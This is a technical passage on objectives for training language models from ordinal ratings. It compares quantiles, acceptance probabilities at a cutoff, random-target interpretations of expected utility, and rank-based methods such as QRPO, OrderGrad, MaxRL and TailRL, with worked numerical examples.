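Some sensitivity is unavoidable, because a small error in the probabilities can move a quantile a long way. This happens even without a series of choices, as C shows. An evaluator who sampled 100 of C's answers would estimate its 0.1-quantile as 1 about 41% of the time, when the sample contained ten or more 1s, and as 4 the rest of the time. Research on softening such jumps continues, for example in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026). For ratings, the simplest remedy would be to average the quantiles at neighboring levels, but that average would again depend on the gaps between categories.

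## The probability of reaching an acceptable rating

Policy C's acceptance probability, the probability that an answer is rated 3 or better, is 0.91. In a sample of 100 answers, the share rated 3 or better estimates this probability and will usually fall between 0.85 and 0.97. This estimate is far steadier than the 0.1-quantile of the same answers, which jumps between 1 and 4 from sample to sample. Like a quantile, the acceptance probability uses only the order of the categories, but it is an average, which makes it much easier to combine across prompts.

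### Cramér, Arrow and Manski

The rule is older than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Manski traces it back at least to 1930, when the mathematician Harald Cramér proposed it in a paper on risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1951) surveyed work on uncertain choices in *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations*, and observed that the probability of an acceptable outcome is itself an expected utility, with a utility of 1 for every acceptable outcome and 0 for the rest.

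Manski suspected that this observation had discouraged people. A utility function with only two values looks rather uninteresting, so researchers working with expected utility had little reason to study it.

Manski arrived at the rule through ordinal utility. His utility mass model maximizes the probability of exceeding a critical value. Relabelling the categories without changing their order leaves that probability unchanged as long as the critical value moves with its category, whereas a quantile takes on its category's new label. The choice of 1 and 0 as utilities doesn't matter either, since any two numbers give the same ranking if a pass gets the higher one.

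The cutoff also sets the attitude to risk, much as α does for quantiles. Suppose a safer policy's cumulative distribution crosses a riskier policy's from below at some rating s. Manski proved that maximizing the probability of exceeding a critical value favors the safer policy if that value is below s and the riskier one if it is s or more, with ties possible in both cases. A's distribution crosses B's at 3, so "3 or better", which requires a rating above 2, favors A, while "4 or better", which requires a rating above 3, favors B.

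### Averaging over prompts

The acceptance probability is an expected utility, so it satisfies independence. In the earlier chatbot example, adding poems that always earn a 5 made a median maximizer switch from a safe 3 on medical questions to a gamble that gives a 5 with probability 0.45 and a 1 otherwise. With a cutoff of 3, the safe answer passes every time and the gamble passes 45% of the time. If half the prompts ask for poems, the overall pass rates are 100% and 72.5%, so the safe answer is still better. With a cutoff of 4, the gamble is better both on the medical questions alone, by 45% to 0, and overall, by 72.5% to 50%. The poems don't change which option is better because they add the same amount to both under either cutoff.

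By the law of total probability, the average of the acceptance probabilities for each prompt equals the acceptance probability over the pooled prompts and responses. This doesn't require deciding how far apart the rating categories are. Manski writes that utility masses, like quantiles, "do not iterate", but this can't be right, because he also accepts that a utility mass is an expected utility, and expected utilities can be averaged in this way.

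Averaging over prompts counts a failed poem and a failed medical answer equally, which is itself a judgement. A developer can weight the prompts differently, or set a cutoff of 4 for medical questions and 3 for poems. The two kinds of rating don't need a common scale, because only passes and failures enter the average.

### Fixing the standard or fixing the probability

The α-quantile is above a rating t exactly when F(t) is still below α. Since the probability of exceeding t is 1 − F(t),

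Q_α > t if and only if P(R > t) > 1 − α.

For example, the 0.1-quantile is at least 3 exactly when more than 90% of answers are rated 3 or higher. A and C meet this requirement, but B does not.

However, maximizing the acceptance probability and maximizing a quantile can lead to different choices. The first raises the share of answers that meet a fixed standard, while the second raises the standard that a fixed share of answers meets. A has the higher probability of "3 or better", at 95% against 91% for C. C has the higher 0.1-quantile because more than 90% of its answers can reach a 4, which is not true of A.

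An improvement can raise the acceptance probability without changing a given quantile. Policy D, which dominates A, has the same 0.1-quantile and median as A, but it raises the probability of a 3 or better from 0.95 to 0.98. The two objectives can also be combined. The best median among A, B and C is 4, which B and C share. If the developer then makes 4 the cutoff, C has the higher acceptance probability, at 0.91 compared with 0.60 for B. A policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the best attainable quantile also attains that quantile, which is why the search method of Gilbert and colleagues works.

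### Choosing the cutoff

The main weakness of the acceptance probability is that someone has to choose the cutoff.

| Lowest acceptable rating | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | A, C, B |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.91 | A, C, B |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.91 | C, B, A |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |

Each policy wins under some cutoff, just as each won under some spacing, so the result still depends on an arbitrary choice. Choosing one cutoff is simpler than choosing the sizes of four gaps, and easier to debate in public, but it is no less extreme an assumption. The mean is a weighted sum of the acceptance probabilities in this table, with the gaps as weights, and a cutoff puts all the weight on one row. A cutoff therefore scores 1, the maximum, on Kaiser and Lepinteur's index of unevenness, while the people they surveyed averaged at most 0.20. If raters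 do think of the steps as roughly equal, a pass-or-fail objective departs from their intentions about as much as any scale can.

A cutoff therefore needs a justification from outside the numbers. The labels on the rating scale offer some guidance, but they don't settle what is acceptable. Engineers who study telephone and video quality commonly use the categories bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, and report the share of ratings that are "good or better". *Of MOS and men*, a paper on video quality, suggests from the wording that acceptable quality would lie between fair and good, which leaves open whether a rating of "fair" is acceptable.

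Users' needs are a better guide, but ratings may not reveal them. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016), in *QoE beyond the MOS*, reanalysed an experiment in which 32 people carried out tasks on websites at different connection speeds. After each condition, participants rated the quality and said whether it was acceptable. They accepted the quality in 20% of the cases they rated "bad". In the condition with the lowest average rating, 1.09 out of 5, nobody rated the quality "fair" or better, yet 27% accepted it. People apparently put up with slow pages as long as they could finish the task. Ratings and acceptance rates were strongly correlated across conditions, at 0.93, but no rating cutoff matched what users would accept. A developer who wants to know whether an answer met someone's need should ask them directly.

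Some cutoffs come from a legal or safety standard. Hoßfeld and colleagues mention telemedicine, which is unsafe to use below a certain quality. Medical researchers who ask patients to rate their own symptoms on a questionnaire similarly have to decide how large an improvement counts as a benefit. They often "anchor" the cutoff to a separate, simpler question. For instance, they may use the average change in score among patients who say they feel a little better.

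The same approach can give meaning to a reward model's scores, which have no natural zero. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sorted a language model's responses into six bands by their harmlessness score, which ran from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 whether each response was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses with scores of −12 or more to be harmless, so −12 was a reasonable cutoff. However, the cutoff depends on the quality of GPT-4's judgement, and it may not suit the model's responses after further training.

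### Reporting every cutoff

A developer who can't justify one cutoff can report the acceptance probability at every cutoff. On a five-point scale, this takes four numbers per policy, which determine the whole distribution. If no policy dominates, these numbers show which policy does better at each cutoff. When the outcome has only two values, as when a program either passes its tests or fails, one probability per policy is enough. Manski and Tetenov prove for statistical decisions that if the loss can take only two values in each state of the world, comparing rules by dominance eliminates exactly the same rules as comparing them by their mean loss.

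Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration proposes plotting the whole cumulative distribution of patients' responses. *Methods for interpreting change over time in patient-reported outcome measures* accepts that these curves are useful but argues that they shouldn't replace a carefully anchored threshold. That seems right for training too, because a policy needs a single quantity to maximize, and a table of four probabilities doesn't provide one. Reports can still include several measures, and *From Theory to Practice*, a SIGMM Records article for network operators, recommends looking at the shares of "good or better" and "poor or worse" ratings as well as the average.

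Reporting results at only one cutoff can mislead. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, American states judged schools by the percentage of students who scored above a "proficient" mark. Ho (2008), in *The Problem With "Proficiency"*, argued that this percentage gives a limited and unrepresentative picture of trends in test scores and of gaps between groups. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0.5 and 0, and everyone gains one point. With a pass mark of 0.25, the pass rates rise from 60% and 40% to 89% and 77%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. With a pass mark of 2, the gap grows from 4 points to 15. Calling the two groups' gains equal is itself a claim about the spacing of the scale. The acceptance probability gives an invariant ranking of policies at a stated cutoff, but the size of one policy's lead there is a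 poor guide to its lead at any other cutoff.

### When the cutoff is uncertain

Often no single cutoff is correct. Janowski, Pinson and colleagues had people choose a movie and press a button whenever the picture quality disturbed them. Their analysis indicated that each viewer had a personal threshold. One group was lenient, while the other set the threshold somewhere between "good" and "excellent".

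A developer can treat such a threshold as random. Let T be the lowest rating that satisfies a randomly chosen user, and suppose that T is independent of the rating R that the response receives. The probability of satisfying the user is

P(R ≥ T) = P(T = 1) + P(T = 2)·P(R ≥ 2) + … + P(T = 5)·P(R ≥ 5).

If T is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5, policy A satisfies the user with probability (1 + 0.95 + 0.30 + 0)/4 = 0.5625. Rescaling A's mean rating of 3.25 so that a 1 counts as 0 and a 5 counts as 1 gives the same value, (3.25 − 1)/4 = 0.5625. Maximizing the mean of equally spaced ratings is the same as maximizing the probability of meeting a standard that is equally likely to be any rating above the lowest.

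Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that any bounded expected utility satisfying mild continuity conditions can be written as the probability of reaching a random target. A bounded, increasing utility function U, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has the properties of a cumulative distribution function, so there is a random target T for which U(x) = P(T ≤ x). If T is independent of the outcome X, the expected value of U(X) is the probability that X is at least T. On a rating scale, the gap between two adjacent labels, divided by the full range of the labels, is the probability that the target is the higher of the two ratings. Labels of 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 for ratings 1 to 5 give a target of 2 with probability 0.6, 3 with probability 0.2, and 4 or 5 with probability 0.1 each.

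The mean and the acceptance probability therefore belong to one family. The acceptance probability is the case where the developer is certain of the target, and the mean of equally spaced ratings is the case where the target is equally likely to be any of the four upper categories. Under this interpretation, the spacing between utilities represents how likely each target is, since whether a response meets a given target depends only on the order of the categories.

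Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own. They proved that if someone's choices obey Savage's axioms, nobody can tell from those choices whether the person is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They also thought targets would be easier to discuss than utility functions. A government contractor may have exact specifications, while a commercial firm has to guess what its customers require.

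The two readings are mathematically equivalent but require different evidence. A developer might choose the labels 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 because falling from a 2 to a 1 could injure someone. On the target reading, the same labels mean that 60% of users are satisfied with anything better than a 1. A survey of users' thresholds could test the claim about satisfaction but not the one about injury. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of the target, one of which is an imperfectly known threshold, and admit that none seems completely convincing.

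It also matters whether users' standards are independent of the ratings they give. Suppose half of the prompts come from novices, who are happy with a 2, and half from experts, who need a 4. One policy gives novices 4s and experts 2s, and another does the reverse. Both have the same pooled distribution of ratings, so their means are equal whatever labels the ratings are given, but the first satisfies half of its users and the second satisfies all of them. For such cases, Bordley and LiCalzi recommend setting a separate target for each situation and averaging the probabilities of success. They also consider people whose standards move partway towards whatever they are offered. This doesn't change the probability of success, because an outcome meets the shifted target exactly when it meets the original one.

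The equivalence can fail when there are several qualities to judge. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions over several attributes are not cumulative distribution functions, and that some cannot be represented in terms of targets. For example, suppose an answer is worth 0.8 if it is only clear or only complete, 1 if it is both, and 0 if it is neither. A cumulative distribution function with these values would have to give one combination of targets a probability of 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6.

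The target must also be the same for all policies. *Risk and Uncertainty*, an essay by the economist Paul Samuelson, points out that rules such as preferring whichever of two policies is more likely to produce the better answer can lead to cycles. Say that policy X always earns a 3, policy Y earns a 5 with probability 0.4 and a 2 otherwise, and policy Z earns a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 1 otherwise. In independent draws, X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 64% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time. A common target prevents such a cycle because it gives each policy a single score.

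### What happens on either side of the cutoff

A pass-or-fail objective ignores differences among passes and among failures. C's probability of a 3 or better would stay at 0.91 if all its 4s became 5s, or if its dangerous 1s became merely useless 2s. An error in the reward can raise the objective only if it moves a response across the cutoff, but the same is true of a real improvement.

With a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of every acceptable response against any failure by the same factor, e^(1/β). The results below use B as the reference policy and β = 0.5, and appear next to those for the mean with equally spaced values from 0 to 1.

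| Rating | Reference (B) | Best for "3 or better" | Best for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.191 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.255 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.510 | 0.651 |

Optimizing the probability of acceptance eliminates slightly more failures than optimizing the mean, but it doesn't change the relative frequencies of the passing ratings. However small β becomes, the share of 5s never exceeds 0.40/0.75, or about 53%, whereas it approaches 100% when the mean is optimized. Among the failures, 1s remain four times as common as 2s.

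Whether this saturation is a fault depends on the task. If a 3 means that the answer fully meets the user's need, there is little reason to optimize for higher ratings, and doing so may do harm if the differences between a 3 and a 5 are mostly errors in the reward. If a 5 is much more useful than a 3, the objective discards useful information from the raters. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that expected reward is particularly relevant for reward models that score responses against a rubric, because the size of the score is then an interpretable signal of performance. For example, a response that satisfies nine items on a checklist is recognizably better than one that satisfies six, but a cutoff at five would count both as equally acceptable.

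Another worry is that results will cluster just above the cutoff. Ho's *Beyond the Bubble* describes growing evidence that proficiency targets led schools to concentrate on students near the mark, who then made disproportionate gains. Schools had little to gain from a student who was sure to pass or sure to fail. A policy needn't behave this way. In the table, the 3s, 4s and 5s all grew in the same proportion, because the KL penalty depends on departures from the reference policy and not on teaching effort. Clustering is more likely if it is easier to train the policy to repair answers that narrowly fail than to produce excellent ones, or if the reference policy already produces many 3s.

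When the cutoff is high, training may rarely sample an acceptable answer. If the cutoff is 5, a policy earns a 5 once in 1,000 answers, and training samples 64 answers to a prompt, about 94% of those batches contain no 5. Every answer in such a batch scores 0, so the scores don't show which came closest. A and C never earn a 5, so they would get no signal at that cutoff, although C is clearly nearer. The mean would at least distinguish C's 4s from its 1s. A developer could start with a lower cutoff and raise it as the policy improves, or maximize the logarithm of the acceptance probability, which gives more weight to progress when success is rare.

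### Two cutoffs

Manski refined the utility mass model as he did the quantile model, by adding a second cutoff that only breaks ties at the first. For example, a developer might first maximize the probability of avoiding a 1 and then, among tied options, maximize the probability of a 4 or better. This rule remains invariant to relabelling and satisfies independence, but it no longer satisfies continuity, because no gain at the second cutoff can make up for any loss at the first.

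In practice the second cutoff would hardly ever matter, because two policies' probabilities of meeting the first almost never match exactly, unlike quantiles on a five-point scale, which often tie. A policy that avoids a rating of 1 in 99.01% of cases would rank above one that does so in 99.00%, even if the second policy gave far more good answers.

A minimum requirement is more useful than a strict priority. The developer could require at least a 90% chance of avoiding a 1 and then maximize the probability of a 4 or better. A and C meet the requirement, and C has the higher probability of a 4 or better, at 0.91 compared with 0.30 for A. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies a similar rule while a model is writing its response, maximizing helpfulness subject to a minimum for harmlessness. In its tests, this beat the best earlier multi-objective method by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 judged the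 response at least as helpful as the alternative. However, its constraint applies to the average harmlessness score. A policy that scored 0 half the time and −24 the other half would meet a minimum of −12, even though half of its responses fell far below it. A constraint on the acceptance probability could rule out such a policy.

Requirements of this kind violate independence. Suppose half of all prompts go to an older model that avoids a rating of 1 only 85% of the time, and the developer chooses between A and C for the rest. With C, the overall chance of avoiding a 1 is 88%, which is too low to meet the requirement. With A, it is 92.5%. The developer therefore has to choose A, although C was better when used for all prompts.

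A weighted sum of the two probabilities avoids both problems. If avoiding a 1 counts w times as much as reaching a 4, A scores w + 0.30 and C scores 0.91w + 0.91, so A wins when w is above about 6.8. This is the same as averaging the ratings with the labels 0, w, w, w + 1 and w + 1, so the result again depends on the spacing between labels. But that spacing is now set by a single number, w, which is how many extra good answers would make up for one more dangerous one.

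## Training on ranks, order statistics and tail probabilities

Several recent training methods work with quantiles, sorted rewards or tail probabilities. They maximize an average of percentile ranks, of sorted rewards or of the logarithms of tail probabilities, rather than a quantile. An average depends on how far apart its values are, so it matters how each method sets those distances.

### Percentile-rank rewards

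A percentile rank is the reverse of a quantile: it starts from an outcome and returns a share. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), replace the reward of a response y to a prompt x with

R_q(x, y) = P(R(x, y′) ≤ R(x, y)),

where y′ is a random response from the reference policy. This is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y.

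The purpose of the change is computational. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy π* equals π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) divided by a normalizing constant, Z(x), which is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's responses. Taking logarithms then gives

R(x, y) − β log Z(x) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

If Z were known, a developer could train on stored responses one at a time, adjusting the policy until the right side of the equation matched the left. But Z is hard to estimate because a few very high rewards dominate the average that defines it. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoid estimating Z by comparing two responses to the same prompt, because Z cancels when one response's equation is subtracted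 from the other's.

Percentile ranks avoid it because their distribution is known in advance. If the reward is continuous, 10% of the reference policy's responses have a rank of at most 0.1, 20% have a rank of at most 0.2, and so on. The ranks are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, and for every prompt

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

Training minimizes the average of

[R_q(x, y) − β log(β(e^(1/β) − 1)) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]².

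At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. Compared with the reference policy, the optimal policy makes a top-ranked response ten times as likely and a median response only 7% as likely. Only responses above roughly the 77th percentile become more likely. Matrenok and colleagues note that this policy resembles best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1 (11 here), which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

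### The reference policy sets the spacing

Relabelling the rewards doesn't change their ranks, because it applies equally to the new response and the reference responses. The objective is therefore ordinally invariant when the reference policy is fixed. It stays invariant when a developer averages it over prompts or adds a KL penalty, either of which would break a quantile's invariance. Ranks always run from 0 to 1, so β also means the same thing whatever the original reward's units.

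The gaps between categories have not gone away, however. They now depend on how often the reference policy earns each rating.

The average rank is closely related to the win rate, the probability that one policy's response to a prompt beats another policy's. B's response beats A's with probability 0.5475 and ties with probability 0.16. If a tie counts as half a win, B's win rate against A is 0.5475 + 0.08 = 0.6275. We get the same number by replacing each of B's ratings with that rating's win rate against A and taking the average. The table shows this calculation for three reference policies, one of which always earns a 2.

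| Reference policy | Value of 1 | of 2 | of 3 | of 4 | of 5 | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.025 | 0.375 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Always a 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.775 | 0.91 |

C ranks first when the reference policy is A, B ranks first when the reference is B itself, and A ranks first when the reference always earns 2. In Castagnoli and Li Calzi's terms, the objective is the probability of reaching a random target, which here is the reward the reference policy would have earned.

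That is a sensible way to measure improvement over an existing model, but it poorly reflects how much each category matters. A never earns a 1 and rarely earns a 2, so with A as the reference, falling from a 2 to a 1 lowers the rank by only 0.025, while falling from a 4 to a 3 lowers it by 0.475. If a 1 means dangerous medical advice and the reference policy is already safe, the objective penalizes dangerous answers barely more than useless ones. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, because the ranks of the reference policy's answers to a prompt spread from 0 to 1 even if the answers are all almost equally good.

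Changing the reference policy during training also changes the spacing. If a developer kept replacing the reference policy with whichever of the earlier policies X, Y and Z had the highest win rate against it, the reference policy would cycle through the three forever.

Ties need careful handling on a coarse rating scale. QRPO defines an answer's rank as the share of reference answers that score no higher, so a tie counts as a full win. With A as the reference, A has an average rank of 0.7575 and B has 0.7075, even though B beats A more often than it loses. A gains more from this rule because two of its answers tie 51.5% of the time. Ties also make the ranks non-uniform, so the formula for the normalizing constant no longer holds. With B as the reference and β = 0.1, the true constant is about 8,900, four times what the formula gives. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for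 rewards with few possible values. Correcting the constant doesn't change the credit for ties, so a developer with five-point ratings should also consider counting each tie as half a win.

### Chat and coding results for QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of responses. DPO uses only which response is better, SimPO is similar but adjusts for length, and REBEL uses the difference between the two rewards. They trained 225 models with each method. For chat, they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, two datasets, and a single reward model. The chat columns below give length-corrected win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge. The last column gives the average percentage of test cases passed on LeetCode programming problems, where the Llama model started at 20.9%.

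| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO had the highest or joint-highest length-corrected score in every column, sometimes by a small margin. Without the correction, DPO and SimPO both beat it for Mistral on Magpie-Air, scoring about 50% to QRPO's 46.6%.

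QRPO differs from its rivals both in using ranks and in learning from single responses. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences, so they don't show that ranks are better than raw rewards. Policies trained with QRPO or REBEL were much less biased towards long answers than those trained with DPO or SimPO. Since REBEL uses raw reward differences, this suggests that ranks weren't responsible for QRPO's lower bias.

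Estimating the ranks also took few reference responses. The best chat models used one per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With a single reference response, the estimated rank can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the new response scored at least as high. This works because the errors average out over many prompts. More reference responses steadily improved the results when the reference model itself generated the training responses. They helped little when a stronger model did, since its responses already outscored most of what the reference model could produce.

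### Weighted order statistics

The j-th order statistic of k sampled rewards is the j-th smallest. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, train policies to maximize a weighted sum of expected order statistics,

w₁E[R₍₁₎] + w₂E[R₍₂₎] + … + w_kE[R₍ₖ₎],

where R₍₁₎ is the lowest reward in the sample, R₍ₖ₎ is the highest, and the developer chooses the weights. Equal weights of 1/k give the mean. Putting all the weight on R₍₁₎ gives the expected worst of k responses, and putting it all on R₍ₖ₎ gives the expected best.

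The j-th of k rewards tends to fall near the quantile at level j/(k + 1), but its expected value is an average over quantiles at all levels:

E[R₍ⱼ₎] = ∫₀¹ Q_u b(u) du.

The weighting b is the density of a Beta(j, k + 1 − j) distribution. For the lower of two rewards, it is 2(1 − u), which falls linearly from 2 at the worst outcomes to 0 at the best. With larger samples, the weighting can concentrate around a single level, but the target becomes a quantile only in the limit.

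Averaging quantiles requires assigning numbers to the categories, so it is not ordinally invariant. One example is the expected value of the lower of two independent ratings. The lower rating reaches a category only if both ratings do, so its expected value follows the same formula as the mean, but with each tail probability squared. For A, with labels 1 to 5, it is 1 + 1² + 0.95² + 0.30² = 2.99. Only B can earn a 5, so changing the top label to 10 changes only B's expected value.

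| Objective | A | C | B, labels 1 to 5 | B, top label 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.25 | 3.73 | 3.55 | 5.55 |
| Lower of two | 2.99 | 3.48 | 2.72 | 3.52 |
| Middle of three | 3.21 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 5.50 |
| Higher of two | 3.51 | 3.98 | 4.38 | 7.58 |

Scoring by the lower of two draws puts A ahead of B, 2.99 to 2.72, when the labels are equally spaced. When the top label is 10, B is ahead of A, 3.52 to 2.99, and slightly ahead of C.

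An advantage of expected order statistics is that they respond to improvements that leave a quantile unchanged. B and C have the same median, but the expected middle of three sampled rewards differs between them. Policy D dominates A but has the same median and 0.1-quantile. The expected lower of two sampled rewards is 3.12 for D and 2.99 for A.

An order statistic can correspond only loosely to a quantile level when samples are small. The lowest of nine rewards nominally sits at level 1/10. Its expected value is highest for A (2.63), followed by C (2.28) and B (1.22), whereas the true 0.1-quantile is highest for C. A developer worried about C's dangerous answers might prefer the order-statistic ranking, but its objective differs from maximizing the 0.1-quantile.

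### Turning sorted rewards into a training signal

Policy-gradient methods sample several responses and give each one an "advantage", a number that sets how strongly to raise or lower its probability. When the objective is the mean, the advantage can be the response's reward minus the average reward of the others in the batch. OrderGrad changes only this calculation. For each response, it averages the chosen order statistic over all groups of k responses that include it, then subtracts the average over all groups of k that leave it out. The expected update equals the gradient of the objective for that k.

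Suppose a batch contains three responses, rated 1, 3 and 4, and the objective is the expected lower rating in a pair. The pairs that include the 4 are {1, 4} and {3, 4}, whose lower ratings average 2. The only pair without it is {1, 3}, whose lower rating is 1, so the response rated 4 gets an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1. The response rated 3 also gets an advantage of 1, because this objective mainly penalizes the worst response. If the objective were the expected higher rating instead, the responses rated 1 and 3 would get equal advantages, and only the response rated 4 would be rewarded.

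| Objective | Response rated 1 | Response rated 3 | Response rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Lower of two | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Higher of two | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

The extra computation takes only about a millisecond for 10,000 rewards. Statistical noise is a bigger problem. In a test with a known gradient, where the target was the average of the worst 20% of outcomes, Parmas and colleagues found that a larger group size k brought the estimate closer to the target on average but made it noisier. k must also be smaller than the number of responses in the batch, so a developer can't directly train for the best of 256 with 64 samples.

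In the main experiments, the researchers trained two language models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems to maximize the average of the top two of four rewards. They compared this with maximizing the best of four rewards and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that subtracts the mean reward for a prompt's responses from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. They drew 1,024 answers to each problem in five benchmarks to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.

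Compared with GRPO, the top-two objective raised average pass@256 by 9.2 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger one. Compared with the best of four, it raised pass@1 by 5.7 and 1.8 points, respectively. Its pass@256 was 2.6 points higher for the smaller model and about the same for the larger one. Increasing the group size from four to six reduced pass@1 but increased pass@256. Because answers to these problems are either right or wrong, the experiments don't test how the choice of spacing affects training.

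Another experiment rewarded correct answers and penalized long ones. Under GRPO, penalizing every response for its length reduced the outputs to short, poor answers. OrderGrad doubled the penalty but applied it only to the two longest of four responses. This eliminated extremely long outputs and kept pass@k close to what it was without a penalty.

### The logarithm of a pass rate

When rewards are pass or fail, the expected reward on a prompt is the pass rate p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL; Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead maximizes the average of log p over prompts. This doesn't change how policies rank on a single prompt, but it gives more weight to hard prompts. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a prompt the policy passes 1% of the time gets 50 times the weight of one it passes half the time.

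For example, suppose one policy passes 50% of the time on each of two prompts, and another passes 90% of the time on one and 20% on the other. The second policy has the higher average pass rate, 55% to 50%, but the first has the higher average log pass rate, −0.69 to −0.86. Both objectives depend only on the pass rate for each prompt, so both are ordinally invariant.

The logarithm has a useful expansion:

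log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Since (1 − p)^k is the probability that k answers all fail, expanding log p in powers of 1 − p shows that its gradient equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary training keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, with N sampled responses, averaging the update directions of only the successful ones gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms. With 16 samples, a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets a weight of about 15, compared with 100 under the full gradient of log p. Sampling more responses usually only reduces noise, but here it also brings the objective closer to log p.

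The update is still zero when every response fails. Tajwar and colleagues report that on mathematical reasoning tasks, MaxRL needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO at test time to perform similarly. *RL2ML* (2026), by Yifu Zheng, generalizes the weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on while keeping the exact match between the objective and its estimator.

### Every threshold at once

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (TailRL), extend MaxRL to graded rewards. Instead of choosing a single pass mark, they use every threshold. For rewards between 0 and 1, the objective is

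J = ∫₀¹ log P(R > τ) dτ,

the average log-probability of exceeding a threshold τ drawn uniformly from the range. Without the logarithm, the integral would be the mean. If the reward is only pass or fail, all the thresholds describe the same event and J reduces to MaxRL's log p.

Applying the expansion of the logarithm at every threshold gives

J = Σ (B_k − 1)/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where B_k is the expected best reward among k responses. This follows because the best of k falls short of a threshold only when all k responses do. The objective therefore combines best-of-k performance for every k, and a finite sample again gives a finite number of terms.

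The training signal is simple to compute. At every threshold, the responses that exceed it share one unit of credit equally, and a response's total credit is the sum of its shares. For ratings of 1, 3 and 4, the responses rated 3 and 4 split the two units between 1 and 3, and the response rated 4 gets the whole unit between 3 and 4. Their credits are 0, 1 and 2, and subtracting the average leaves advantages of −1, 0 and +1. These are one third of the sum of the "mean" and "higher of two" rows in the earlier table of advantages, because subtracting the average removes one term from the series, which with three responses leaves the mean plus half the best of two.

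On a rating scale, J is a weighted sum of log P(R ≥ 2), log P(R ≥ 3) and so on. Each weight is the gap between adjacent labels divided by the full range of the labels. The table shows J for equally spaced labels when we keep different numbers of terms.

| Terms | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equivalent to the mean) | −0.44 | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| 2 | −0.62 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| 16 | −1.16 | −0.48 | −0.92 |
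| All | −∞ | −0.48 | −∞ |

A and C never earn a 5, so for both policies the last term is log 0 and the full objective is minus infinity. Changing the spacing can't fix this, because any positive gap below the top category makes the sum minus infinity. A policy that earned a 5 once in a million answers and a 1 every other time would score about −13.8 and, absurdly, rank above A.

The theory therefore assumes that the objective is finite. This is reasonable for a language model, because it gives every possible response of bounded length some probability. If no response could earn a 5, the average would stop at the highest attainable reward. In practice, a threshold that no sampled response reaches adds nothing to the update. But the example shows how strongly the objective favors rare, excellent responses, and why it would suit a brainstorming tool better than a source of medical advice.

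With a finite number of terms, the spacing between labels can reverse the ranking. If the labels are 0, 6, 8, 9.8 and 10, the top two differ by only 0.2. With 16 terms, C then ranks first at −0.16, and A moves just ahead of B, at −0.29 to −0.30.

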